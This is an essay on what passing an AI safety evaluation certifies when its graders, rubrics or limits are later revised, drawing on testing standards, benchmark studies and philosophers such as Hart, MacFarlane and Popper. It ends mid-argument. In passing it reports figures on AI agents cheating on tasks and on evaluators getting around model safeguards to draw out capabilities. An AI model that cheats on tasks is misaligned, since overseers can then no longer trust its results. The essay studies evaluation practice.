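# What a pass on an AI safety evaluation certifies when its criteria may be revised

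## What a pass consists of and how its criteria come to be revised

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system does something dangerous, or could if someone tried to make it. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. Many of the tests end in a verdict, such as that a chatbot "passed" or that a model stayed below the level of dangerous ability at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards. Both verdicts count as a pass.

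Evaluators often revise safety tests after using them. They correct errors in answer keys, replace the software that marks the replies, add harms nobody had thought of, or change the limit for passing. An unchanged model can therefore pass a test in spring and fail the revised version in autumn. It is then unclear what the spring verdict established. The verdict may have been true when it was given and later superseded by the revision, it may have been wrong from the start, or it may never have been a statement about the model's safety at all.

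When NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on its draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, it wrote that consistent ways of running and reporting such tests were "only beginning to emerge". UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too immature for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

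### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts from a construct, the property that the evaluators want to measure, such as willingness to help with biological weapons. They can rarely observe it directly, so they measure a proxy, such as whether the model can give technically sound laboratory protocols or how much planning time a volunteer saves by using it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer that many such measures are imperfect proxies for the actual risk.

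The tasks are what the system has to respond to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is the developer's public report on tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. It describes a basic test of harmful requests with prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Other tasks run over a whole conversation, or give the model tools and a job to finish.

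The result also depends on how the evaluators set the system up. In that same test, the model gave a harmless reply to 94.67% of the prompts when the testers reached it through the programming interface without further instructions. On Anthropic's consumer site, where a standing text of instructions (a system prompt) precedes each conversation, the figure was 99.53%. The same underlying model thus failed more than ten times as often through the programming interface. For tests of ability, the set-up includes elicitation, the effort to draw out the most that a model can do. UK AISI does this by rewording prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, getting around its safeguards and connecting it to software tools, but concedes that it still falls far short of what a determined user might achieve.

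The grader decides whether each output counts as unsafe. It can be a person, a few lines of code or another language model using a rubric written by specialists. Graders differ in strictness. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively, and its grader flagged many such replies even where they discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would have given the same replies a higher score.

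The choice of grader can change which agents pass a test. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a study of automatically built tests for AI agents, found that using a grading model from a different model family raised scores by about 11.5 points but left the agents in the same order. A shift like this can change which agents pass if the limit stays the same. The study concluded that anyone who changes the grader has to set new limits.

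The limit is the score at which the verdict changes. It can be absolute or relative, and AILuminate, a chatbot safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses both kinds. A system earns "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its responses are violating, and "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system. If a safer reference system replaced the current one, some "Good" systems would drop a grade.

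The last component is the decision rule, which turns a score and a limit into a verdict. For laboratories that test physical goods, the standard ISO/IEC 17025 defines it as a rule that describes how the laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it declares that an item meets a requirement (quoted in MHForce, 2026). The most basic rule is simple acceptance, under which the German testing company TÜV Rheinland compares the measured value with the limit and writes "Pass" or "Fail" without considering the uncertainty (*Decision Rule*, 2022). A more cautious laboratory adds a guard band, a margin by which the item has to clear the limit.

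Together these parts make up the criteria. The criteria as they stood on a given date are a criteria version.

### What a pass means for behaviour and for ability

A behaviour test examines what a system does when someone asks it for something harmful and, in the simplest case, whether it refuses. The system passes if it gives few enough unsafe replies, but evaluators often publish only the rate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, reports the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on its task, which was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. That figure and Anthropic's 94.67% are both scores, and someone has to set a limit before either can count as a pass.

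A capability test measures what a model can do, whether or not it normally would, and the model passes by failing at dangerous tasks. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, insists on separating what a model can do from what it normally does, since a model can be highly capable in a risky field while its safeguards keep users from reaching that capability. For the same reason, testers try to prevent refusals. Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safeguards, because a refusal would have looked like inability. A false pass on a capability test is therefore more likely to result from weak elicitation, whereas one on a behaviour test is more likely to result from a grader that overlooks harm.

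A capability threshold is the line a model has to stay below in a capability test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company safety policies, nine of which contain such thresholds. Some individual tests have numerical thresholds. For example, Anthropic tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. The test's "low concern" level is set at meeting all five grading criteria for all ten target pathogens by at least one method, and Mythos 5.1 did this for only one pathogen. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold matters more and is not numerical. A model crosses it if it could replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic determined, with some stated uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this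 threshold, based on expert interviews with the model, a tabletop exercise with biologists and automated tests. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence from outside, noted that much of the assessment depends on evaluations that people have to run by hand.

A verdict of this sort still has criteria, including the wording of the threshold, the choice of experts and the rubric they filled in. All of these can change before the next model arrives.

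### Repair, redefinition, limit change and retirement

A repair corrects an error in the test without changing the construct. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports corrections to a two-year-old test of office work for AI agents. The same model, GPT-4, scored 49% on the original version and 57% on the corrected one. The researchers had changed the wording or the answer key in 56 tasks, 8% of the total. The share rises to about 14% if it includes fixes to the rules for whether a correct attempt may pass, such as no longer requiring one order of steps. Because GPT-4 itself had not improved, comparing its original score with a 2026 model's score on the corrected test would credit the newer model with eight points that came from the corrections.

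A redefinition changes what the test is supposed to measure. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) presents the predecessor of AILuminate, which listed 13 kinds of hazard and tested for seven. Version 1.0 tests for 12, so a good result on it covers more kinds of hazard, even though both are "safety" results. A redefinition can also change a single rule. When Anthropic replaced its conversation tests on influence operations (the covert manipulation of public opinion) in September 2026, it added subtler scenarios and began to grade partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful, even where the model does not complete the request.

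A limit change alters the score a system needs to pass, but not the score it gets. An example from outside safety is MLPerf, a competition in how fast computer systems can train AI models. Each trained model must reach a set quality, and the organisers once raised that target for image recognition to 75.9% to keep up with the state of the art. A run that ended just under the new target no longer counted, though its result was no worse than before.

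Evaluators also retire tests, most often because the tests have saturated, meaning that nearly every new model gets about the same score and the results no longer distinguish safer or more capable models from others. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel, Soni and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 tests of language models and found nearly half of them saturated, the older ones more often. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that models were becoming too capable for tests of hacking skill in particular. Saturation can make a result inconclusive while a test is still in use. On Anthropic's test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with a danger threshold, but the company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its human targets were simulated.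 Anthropic also plans to drop the DNA-screening test because it doubts that the scores show much about whether the designs would work biologically.

In practice, revisions often combine more than one kind of change, and the people who make them do not always say which. Several tables in Anthropic's system card note that older models' figures differ from those in earlier cards "due to routine evaluation updates". Anthropic updated its test of virology knowledge, for example, so that newer models could reason before answering. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version, and they scored 0.55 and 0.59 under the new one. Anthropic sees no meaningful difference in these numbers, and both models stay far above the threshold it had set, the human experts' average of 0.221. The verdict therefore stayed the same even though the models' order reversed, whereas in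 *Benchmark Factory* the level changed and the order did not.

### Passing under a version

Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 AI tests, gives every test a version number. Its *Task Versioning* rules require the number to go up whenever a change could make the same model's results differ between versions. Such changes include bug fixes that affect results, new data, new prompts and new scoring logic. Readers can see from the number that they shouldn't compare results across versions, but they can't tell whether a change repaired the test or redefined it, because both raise the number by one.

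The same habit gives a useful notation. Number the criteria versions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let *k* stand for any one of them. For a behaviour test, the statement "model *m* passes under version *k*" then means

*u*ₖ(*m*) ≤ *L*ₖ

where *u*ₖ(*m*) is the number of *m*'s recorded replies that the version *k* grader marks unsafe, and *L*ₖ is the limit in version *k*. (For a capability test, put the ability score in place of *u*.) "*m* is safe" is a different statement. It contains no *k*. There is no contradiction in *m* passing under version 1 and failing under version 2, any more than in a car meeting one year's emissions standard and missing the next. But *m* cannot, in one and the same sense, both be safe and not be safe.

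Metrologists draw a similar distinction. According to OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to deciding whether goods meet a specification, an item conforms if the true value of the measured property lies within the permitted range, but the inspector has to decide from an uncertain measurement. A gauge block has a length regardless of which instrument the inspector uses, but people dispute whether a chatbot has a degree of safety independent of anyone's criteria.

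### A thousand requests

Suppose evaluators send model *m* 1,000 harmful requests, and the model passes if the grader marks at most 10 replies unsafe. The grader marks 8, so *m* passes under version 1 of the evaluation. Some months later the evaluators revise the grader and call the revised evaluation version 2. They keep the same requests and limit, and run the revised grader on the recorded replies, which is known as re-scoring. It marks the original 8 replies and 6 others unsafe, for a total of 14, so *m* fails under version 2.

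The figure of 8 was uncertain even before anyone revised anything. The 1,000 requests are a sample of the many that people might send, and *m* may answer the same request differently on another day. Treating the requests as independent draws, the 95% interval for 8 in 1,000 runs from about 0.35% to 1.6%. Those are the long-run rates of unsafe replies that fit reasonably well with the result, given version 1's grader. The limit corresponds to 1%, which lies inside the interval. So under simple acceptance some luck is involved: a model with a long-run rate of 1.2% would still pass about one run in three. Evaluators who wanted the whole interval below 1% would need a guard band, and could accept no more than 3 unsafe replies. (Requests also vary in difficulty, which the simple interval glosses over. NIST has published a fuller statistical treatment, worked out on 22 language models and three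 popular tests.)

All of that is sampling error, which arises even when the criteria are fixed. The rise from 8 to 14 comes from the change of grader, since both graders scored the same replies and *m* produced no new ones. The interval around 14 in 1,000 runs from about 0.8% to 2.3% and overlaps with the first, but the difference could be put down to chance only if the evaluators had collected two separate sets of replies. More data would not remove the difference either. With 10,000 requests and 80 unsafe replies, the interval shrinks to roughly 0.6% to 1.0%, but a grader that flags 6 more in every thousand will now flag 60 more, so the two versions will still differ by 0.6 percentage points.

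For sampling error, Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* recommends treating differences within about two standard errors as noise, or testing on more items. When the evaluation's version has changed, it recommends running the older model on the new version or the newer model on the old one. In its example, the new version of a test of machine-learning skill allows more time per task, so some or all of a newer model's higher score could come from the extra time.

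An automatic grader is also somewhat inconsistent. In *Benchmark Factory*, two runs of the same grader agreed at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. For simplicity, both graders in the 1,000-request example always give the same answer to the same text.

A similar flip happened in the opposite direction in *Beyond Omission* (2026), a study of how well language models convey critical information in Bengali and English. Before using their automatic grader, the researchers required it to match human reviewers on every safety check in a set. The first version matched on 25 of 30. They revised the procedure, froze it, and tested it on new material, where it matched on 95 of 99 and failed again. Human raters then reassessed the eight items on which the grader and reviewers had disagreed across the whole trial, without knowing the earlier ratings. They changed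 six of the reference answers, every time towards the grader, and against the corrected references the grader met the requirement. The researchers disclose this and still report 95 of 99 as the result before the corrections, which seems wise. The raters may well have been right about all six, but because they reassessed only the disagreements, their review could raise the agreement and could not lower it.

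A later score is not automatically better, because re-scoring can introduce its own errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) re-scored public recordings from τ²-bench, a test for AI agents, with four builds of its grading software. In the banking tasks, no pass turned into a fail, but the new code reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 entries and lifted one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In the telecom tasks, the software replayed each recording without the tools that the simulated customer had used and, without raising an error, graded as if the customer's actions had never taken effect.

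### What was true before the revision

Revising the criteria does not change the fact that *m* gave 1,000 replies and the first grader flagged 8 of them. But people wanted the pass to assure them that *m* was safe, at least in this respect, and the counts alone can't establish that, because the six extra replies flagged under version 2 could have different explanations. If those replies contained full instructions in Hindi and the old grader read Hindi badly, then version 2 is a repair, the right count was always 14, and the pass looks like a mistake. If they gave partial help and stopped, which version 1 allowed and version 2 does not, then version 2 is a redefinition. In that case the old grader missed nothing under the rules then in force, and it is much less obvious that anyone was wrong.

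There are five main answers to what the pass under version 1 amounted to:

1. It is a record that *m* conformed to a dated standard, which was true when the evaluators issued it and remains true whatever they do to the test later.
2. It was fallible evidence about a fact that does not depend on the test, namely how safe *m* is, and a later version may show that the evidence misled.
3. It showed that *m* satisfied criteria that partly fix what "safe" means, so a change of criteria can change the question as well as the answer.
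4. It was truth-like to the degree that it would survive later revisions of an admissible kind, and if version 2 is one of those, it fell short.
5. It certifies only those conclusions that a separate argument, running from the score to a particular claim or use, can support.

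## The view that a pass records conformity to a dated standard

The simplest answer is that "*m* passed" is short for "*m* met version *k* of the criteria on date *t*." In the 1,000-request example, the pass records that the version 1 grader marked 8 of *m*'s replies unsafe when the limit was 10. When the version 2 grader later marks 14 unsafe, that record remains true because it is about version 1.

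### What the full sentence contains

Testing laboratories already spell out their verdicts. ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, explains in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) that under ISO/IEC 17025 a laboratory that declares an item to conform must identify the results the statement covers, the specification the item met and the decision rule. The decision rule matters because a laboratory could accept an item with a narrow guard band and reject it, on the same measurement, with a wider one. Similarly, *m*, with 8 unsafe replies, passes under simple acceptance but fails under the guard band that allows only 3. If evaluators report just "passed", readers can't tell which of these claims they are making.

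MLCommons similarly requires anyone who quotes an official AILuminate grade to give the language, the benchmark's full name and version number, the system, and the date they retrieved the result.

The tested system needs a label as exact as the criteria's. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what AI providers disclose about changes to released models, distinguishes names such as "latest", which a provider can reassign to a new model, from identifiers that always refer to the same model. If evaluators record in spring that "latest" met version 1, a reader in autumn may not know which model they tested. For tests run in a simulator, *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), an audit of a safety leaderboard for robot-control models, recommends a version card that also records the exact grading code, simulator version, starting conditions and random seeds.

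Once the evaluators have specified all this, the verdict is a statement about a past event. A later revision of the criteria cannot change whether that statement is true, just as a new tax rate cannot change whether someone paid last year's tax.

On this reading, a developer and a critic can also settle whether *m* met version 1 by checking the logs, and argue separately about whether version 1 was strict enough. The reading also gives evaluators a reason to finalize the criteria before they see the results. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical work, reports a case in which the stress ratios were favourable but the evaluation lacked evidence, required by the approved criteria, that the calculations had converged on a stable answer. The affected clauses went to adjudication without a PASS, and nobody changed the criteria to let them pass.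 The evaluation step itself received a PASS because it had applied the approved criteria as specified. The framework distinguishes that PASS, which records that the procedure was followed correctly, from readiness for deployment.

### Hart's scorer

A dated record can still be wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961), while arguing against the slogan that the law is whatever the courts say it is.

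Hart starts with people playing a game without an official scorer. When players state the score, they apply the scoring rule as well as they can, and they mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings nobody may challenge. In one sense the score is now what the scorer says it is, since a player's contrary figure has no effect on the result. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If a drunk or honestly mistaken scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling was wrong. Such rulings are final but not infallible. A right of appeal doesn't remove the problem, because the people who decide the last appeal can also err.

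Hart contrasts this with a game called "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer therefore cannot make a mistake, and players' statements about the score can only be predictions of what the scorer will announce. In an ordinary game, a player who insists that the batsman never moved is making a claim about what happened, not predicting the scorer's decision.

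An evaluator's verdict is often final in practice. The company releases the model, and an error that someone finds a year later does not undo the release. Whether the verdict can also be mistaken, by the very version it cites, depends on what counts as meeting that version. Suppose version 1 comes with a written rubric, under which full instructions for causing serious harm are unsafe in any language. Let *r*₁(*m*) be the number of *m*'s replies that are unsafe under the rubric, correctly applied, and keep *u*₁(*m*) for the number that the grader marked. "*m* met version 1" can then mean either

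*u*₁(*m*) ≤ *L*₁ (by the grader's marks)

or

*r*₁(*m*) ≤ *L*₁ (by the rubric).

If the six extra replies gave full instructions in Hindi, which the old grader read badly, then *u*₁(*m*) is 8 and *r*₁(*m*) is 14. The marks stay within the limit, but by the rubric *m* never met version 1. If the six replies gave only partial help, which the version 1 rubric allowed, both numbers are 8 and the pass stands whether judged by the marks or by the rubric.

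So the claim that no revision can falsify a pass needs a qualification. A revision cannot make a true record false, but the people working on it may discover that the record was false from the start. Someone who wants to rule that out too can say that a pass records only the marks the grader gave. The record could then be false only through something like a miscount, a mislabelled model or a damaged log. But on this view the grader can no longer misjudge a reply. The evaluation becomes a game of scorer's discretion, in which the correct mark is whatever a fairly consistent program gives. Outside researchers who read the six Hindi replies and objected could not be right. Evaluators don't usually treat their graders this way. *Beyond Omission* compared its grader with human reviewers, which makes sense only if a grader can get a reply wrong.

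Errors under a fixed rule are easiest to see where the rule leaves no room for judgement. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested AI agents in software that changes while they work. In one task, an agent approves an insurance claim after the policy's limit has changed. The correct amount is the claim minus the deductible (the part the customer pays) or the current limit, whichever is smaller. For a claim of $900 with a $100 deductible and a new limit of $700, the correct amount is $700. A grader that accepted $800 would be making an error even though the rule had not changed.

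The researchers fixed their criteria before the runs and used separate code to re-check the verdicts from archived evidence. They then tested the grading on deliberately corrupted records. It accepted none of the 26 records in one set as clean, but it caught only 25 of 39 in an externally generated set, where simple log checks caught 4. Because the corruption was deliberate, the 14 misses don't indicate the error rate on ordinary runs, but they do show that an evaluator with fixed criteria can still make mistakes.

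A rule may also fail to settle a case. Hart's example is a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but does not settle whether a child may drive an electric toy car there. The people who made the rule didn't foresee the toy car, so they never decided what they wanted done about it. Whoever rules on the case has to choose, and that choice makes the aim of the ban more definite. A rubric against "instructions" could leave the same kind of doubt about a reply that works half the steps into a short story. If 8 of *m*'s replies are clearly unsafe and 6 more are doubtful in this way, *m* meets the limit of 10 only if the evaluators count at most 2 of the 6. Until they decide, the rubric does not settle whether *m* met version 1.

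Scorers have discretion in doubtful cases, but not over the whole evaluation. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that Hart accepted that judges have discretion and denied only that it covers every case. Rules need a core of clear cases. Even a legal duty to provide a "safe system" of work, another of Hart's examples, has some plain violations. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is similarly loose. Experts can reasonably disagree about a model near the line, but it would be an error to conclude that a model that failed school biology could replace a world-leading specialist.

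Hart also argued that a game can tolerate only so much error in scoring. A game with an occasional bad ruling is still cricket, but if the scorer disregards the rule often enough and the players accept the rulings, they are playing a different game, scorer's discretion. By the same reasoning, if a grader regularly departs from the published rubric and nobody corrects it, its passes no longer record conformity to that rubric.

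### The issuer's standard and the reader's standard

In conversation people drop the version number and say that *m* passed. Someone who comes across that sentence in autumn, when version 2 is in force, has to decide which standard is meant. It could be the issuer's standard (the criteria in force when the evaluators gave the verdict) or the reader's standard (the criteria in force when someone reads the verdict).

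The philosopher John MacFarlane (2005), in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, worked out the terms for this choice. MacFarlane separates the context in which someone uses a sentence from the context in which someone assesses it, and calls a sentence assessment-sensitive if its truth can vary with the context of assessment as well. Let *i* be the version in force when the evaluators issue the verdict, and *j* the version in force when someone reads it. Then "*m* passed" is true

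- on the issuer's standard, if *u*ᵢ(*m*) ≤ *L*ᵢ;
- on the reader's standard, if *u*ⱼ(*m*) ≤ *L*ⱼ.

Only the reader's standard makes the sentence assessment-sensitive. For the verdict that the evaluators issued in spring under version 1, the results are:

| | Read in spring (version 1 in force) | Read in autumn (version 2 in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer's standard | True (8 ≤ 10) | True (8 ≤ 10) |
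| Reader's standard | True (8 ≤ 10) | False (14 > 10) |

In *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, Wright (2016) describes the issuer's option for matters of taste, which is to judge each assertion by its author's standards. Two people with opposite tastes can then both speak truly.

In spring the two standards give the same result, as they always do on the day of issue, because *i* and *j* are then the same. Evaluators who want to speak truly will therefore announce the same passes under either standard. MacFarlane locates the practical difference in retraction. According to MacFarlane's later work, speakers must take back an earlier assertion if it is not true as used then and assessed now. In the example given there, a boy of ten loves fish sticks and calls them tasty, but at twenty he dislikes them. If "tasty" is assessment-sensitive, he must now take back his old assertion.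 If its truth depends on the taste he had at ten, he can let the assertion stand. Similarly, the reader's standard requires the evaluators to retract *m*'s pass in autumn. Under the issuer's standard the pass stands, although they could not issue a new one under version 2.

Speakers who retract a claim in this sense no longer have to defend it, and other people may no longer rely on their word for it. Retracting a claim does not mean admitting fault for having made it. MacFarlane gives the example of someone who announces, on good evidence, that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch, and then hears that Jack has broken his leg. The speaker takes the announcement back but was right to make it. The spring evaluators could likewise withdraw *m*'s pass without having been careless.

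The reader's standard has some merit. MacFarlane defends it for the word "know" partly because it gives people less to remember. If people keep track of who knows what in order to decide whom to rely on now, they can discard whatever fails by current standards and need not remember the standard behind every old claim. A hospital choosing a chatbot today would similarly get more use from a list of systems that meet the current criteria than from an archive of grades under five versions.

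But a verdict on the reader's standard is no longer a record. If the evaluators have deleted *m*'s replies, they cannot work out *u*₂(*m*) and do not know whether they have to retract. If version 2 contains new requests, there is no count to compare with the limit until someone tests *m* on them. If the six replies gave partial help and version 3 permits partial help again, the count returns to 8 and the spring verdict becomes true once more, although nobody has learned anything new about *m*. An investigator who wants to know whether a developer kept a promise to release only models that had passed needs the issuer's standard, since the developer could hardly have complied with criteria that did not exist yet.

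Standards bodies let whoever writes a reference to another standard choose which edition it means. Under the usual ISO/IEC wording, a dated reference means only the edition cited, and an undated one means the latest edition. This convention covers requirements that one document takes from another, not past verdicts, but evaluators can likewise name the version they used. If they write "passed version 1", later readers know that the pass refers to the standard the issuer applied.

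### From "conformed" to "safe"

One objection is that hardly anyone cares about conformity as such. A school gives its pupils a chatbot because it believes the chatbot is safe. If the pass meant only that a grader marked 8 replies out of 1,000, it did not establish that the chatbot was safe.

A defender of the record view can reply that the school itself infers "safe" from "conformed", and that this inference needs separate grounds. The result *u*₁(*m*) ≤ 10 does not by itself imply anything about *m*'s behaviour in a classroom. The school also needs a premise such as "systems that meet version 1 seldom harm children", which the test result does not supply. MLCommons warns on its results page that the AILuminate tests have only "negative predictive power", so a system can do well on them without being safe. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* adds that the prompts are artificial,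 that the benchmark does not test sustained interactions, and that a good grade indicates relative safety within the tested scope. That scope does not include a pupil talking to the chatbot every evening for a term.

The reply is logically correct but less convincing about who should carry the risk. ILAC also assigns the risk of false acceptance to the recipient of a laboratory's statement. That risk can be large, since under simple acceptance an item that measures exactly at the limit may have an even chance of lying beyond it. But that recipient is a customer who has agreed to the decision rule or asked for a specification that contains it. The school agreed to no such rule and has probably never seen the rubric. Grades called "Excellent" and "Good" also encourage the inference that MLCommons warns against. *SoK* (2026) says people misread security certificates in the same way, taking a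 bounded survey of weaknesses for unbounded testing. Evaluators who object that they only said "conformed" may be right about what their statement meant and still have misled people.

### Why anyone would prefer version 2

The record view has more trouble explaining revisions. Evaluators claim to improve their criteria as well as change them. MLCommons, for example, invites feedback on AILuminate "to improve future versions". If a pass records only conformity, then versions 1 and 2 are two standards, *m* met one and not the other, and it is hard to see what "improve" could mean.

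Part of it can be explained. Where the rubric stays the same and the new grader follows it more faithfully, the new grader is better by the rubric's standard, which accounts for the case of the Hindi replies. A version can also be better because it is clearer, cheaper or more repeatable, but these qualities are not enough on their own. A grader that flagged every reply containing the letter *q* would have all three, and nobody would call it an improvement.

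Neither explanation covers the partial-help case. The evaluators changed the rubric itself, so faithfulness to the rubric cannot have been their reason. Presumably they changed it because they had come to think that partial help can get people hurt, but the record contains only replies, marks and a limit, and nothing about harm. A defender might appeal to a higher standard, such as a charter that commits the evaluators to covering all serious harms. But the evaluators can revise the charter too, which raises the question of whether the new charter is better than the old one. If the latest version is best by definition, this is scorer's discretion again, except that the discretion belongs to the people who write the rules.

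Hart's park rule avoids this difficulty. Whoever banned vehicles wanted peace and quiet and can consider how much of it to give up for children with toy cars, so an amendment can serve that aim well or badly. To call version 2 better in the same sense, evaluators need an aim independent of both versions, and a fault in version 1 does not show that version 2 serves that aim. *Rewarding Success as Risk* established a definite defect in the leaderboard's old grader but cautions that this does not validate the new one. A robot's conformity to either grader does not show whether that grader's scores match people's judgements of safety.

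## The view that a pass is fallible evidence about a fact

The evaluators need an aim that does not depend on either version. On the second answer, that aim is to find out whether *m* is safe. On this view, a grader's marks do not determine whether *m* is safe, but a pass is evidence that it is. Version 2 improves on version 1 if it gives better evidence about the same question.

Medical tests work this way. Suppose a laboratory tests a blood sample for an infection and gets a negative result, then years later runs a more sensitive test on the same sample and gets a positive one. The patient was infected when the sample was taken, whichever test the laboratory used, and the first test missed it. Likewise, if six of *m*'s replies contained full instructions in Hindi, they were dangerous on the day *m* wrote them, and the old grader missed them.

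The view needs a definite meaning for "safe". Suppose for now that *m* is safe if at most 1% of its replies to the harmful requests it will receive would really help someone cause serious harm, and let θ be the actual percentage. Nobody can observe θ, because most of those requests haven't been sent yet. The evaluators saw 8 flagged replies in 1,000 and inferred that θ is at most 1%. An unlucky sample, a bad grader, or a set of requests unlike the ones people send could have misled them. A revision can reduce any of these risks without changing θ.

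### Fallible grounds and false claims

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce named fallibilism in the nineteenth century. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* describes it as the thesis that no justification for a belief, however good, rules out all rational doubt. Most philosophers who study knowledge accept this and still think people know a good deal.

Peirce knew the problem from practical work. In the 1870s, while measuring gravity for the US Coast Survey, he showed that a pendulum stand then common in Europe swayed slightly as the pendulum swung. The swaying made each swing take longer, so the measured values of gravity were slightly too low and had to be corrected. Gravity was the same before and after the correction, and scientists had had good reason to accept the older figures even though they were wrong.

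Peirce also compared good reasoning to a cable, in which many slender fibres together carry a load that none could carry alone. Anthropic's verdict on the CB-2 threshold is a bit like this, since it drew on several kinds of evidence, so a defect in one would weaken the support for the verdict but not remove it.

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, defended a stricter fallibilism in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). No number of observations can prove a universal law, but one counterexample can refute it. Likewise, a thousand refusals cannot prove that *m* never gives out weapons instructions, but a single reply containing them can disprove it. One such reply is weaker evidence against a claim about a rate, such as θ ≤ 1%. Popper thought people could be wrong about counterexamples too, because somebody has to accept a report of what happened. He compared science to a building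 on piles driven into a swamp, deep enough to hold for the time being but never down to bedrock. A grader's marks can also be relied on for the time being, but they remain open to revision.

Popper still believed in truth despite this. *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) compares it to a mountain peak wrapped in cloud. Climbers may be unable to tell the main summit from a lesser one, but the main summit still exists. Popper did deny that surviving a test makes a theory more probable, and said it shows only how the theory has done so far. Most fallibilists now think, against Popper, that evidence can support a claim without guaranteeing it. People who rely on a pass need this to be true, because they want to know how *m* will behave in the future.

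Fallibilism is easy to overstate. If evaluators keep finding faults in their tests, then the claim that *m* is safe might be wrong. The faults don't show that it is wrong, which would require θ to be above 1%. They also don't show that the claim has no truth value, as it might if "safe" were so loose that nothing settled whether it applied to *m*, like "vehicle" and the electric toy car in Hart's park. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against a similar mistake in popular talk about science, where people move from "only a theory" to "fallible" and then to "false".

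The encyclopedia also distinguishes being fallible from going out of date. Australia has more than a thousand kangaroos today, and that would still be true of today even if only five were left in two days. Similarly, if *m*'s developer retrains it in summer and the new model gives dangerous instructions, the spring verdict may still have been true of the spring model. But a revision of the criteria can show that the verdict was false even of the spring model.

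### Rebutting and undercutting a pass

Support for a belief is defeasible if it is good as it stands but further information could remove it. In the paper *Defeasible Reasoning* (1987), the American philosopher John Pollock called such information a defeater and distinguished two kinds. Suppose an observer believes that an object is red because it looks red. If a trustworthy person who has examined the object says that it is white, that is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to believe that the object is not red. If the observer instead learns that red lamps are shining on the object, that is an undercutting defeater. The object would look red under those lamps whatever its colour, so its look is no longer a reason to believe that it is red, but the lamps are not a reason to believe that it is white.

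A newly discovered grader error normally undercuts a pass. Suppose the evaluators learn that the version 1 grader often misjudges Hindi text, but nobody has checked *m*'s Hindi replies. The grader would probably have passed those replies whether or not they were harmless, so its failure to flag them is very weak evidence that they were. The discovery gives the evaluators a reason to withdraw confidence in the verdict, but no reason to think that *m* helps people do harm in Hindi.

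If people who read Hindi check the replies and find six sets of full instructions, the count rises to 14. That is a rebutting defeater, because it is direct evidence that *m* does what the test was meant to detect (although, with only 1,000 requests, θ could still be below 1%). If they find nothing harmful, the count stays at 8 and is better supported than before. Pollock allowed for this kind of recovery. Someone who learns that the red lamps were switched off can go back to trusting how the object looks.

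Undercutting also applies to failures. If a model fails because the grader flags replies that discourage drug use, learning this weakens the evidence that the model is unsafe, though it doesn't show that it is safe.

METR has raised both kinds of objection to Anthropic's verdicts on automated research, meaning AI that speeds up research and development, including of AI itself. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the company's models and safeguards together, rated this risk "very low". Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.613 on one automated test suite, above the limit of 0.6, so the suite could no longer rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also asked 16 of its technical staff whether, with better tooling, the model could probably replace such a researcher within three months. None thought so. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated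 R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding undercuts the verdict, which may still have been correct.

METR went further in November, after Anthropic had given it extensive access to non-public data. By then the dispute was about an early-warning threshold, which a model crosses if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged that its research had become much faster but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This is a tentative reason to think Anthropic's verdict false, so it rebuts the verdict. Both organisations also treat the matter as one of fact, because they disagree about what was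 happening inside Anthropic in July, which neither report could change.

### How much a defect should lower confidence

A simple formula shows how far an undercutting defeater should move someone. Call the criteria valid if they are good enough for their verdict on a system like *m* to be trusted, even if they contain minor errors. Either the criteria are valid or they are not, and the probability that *m* is safe is an average over the two cases:

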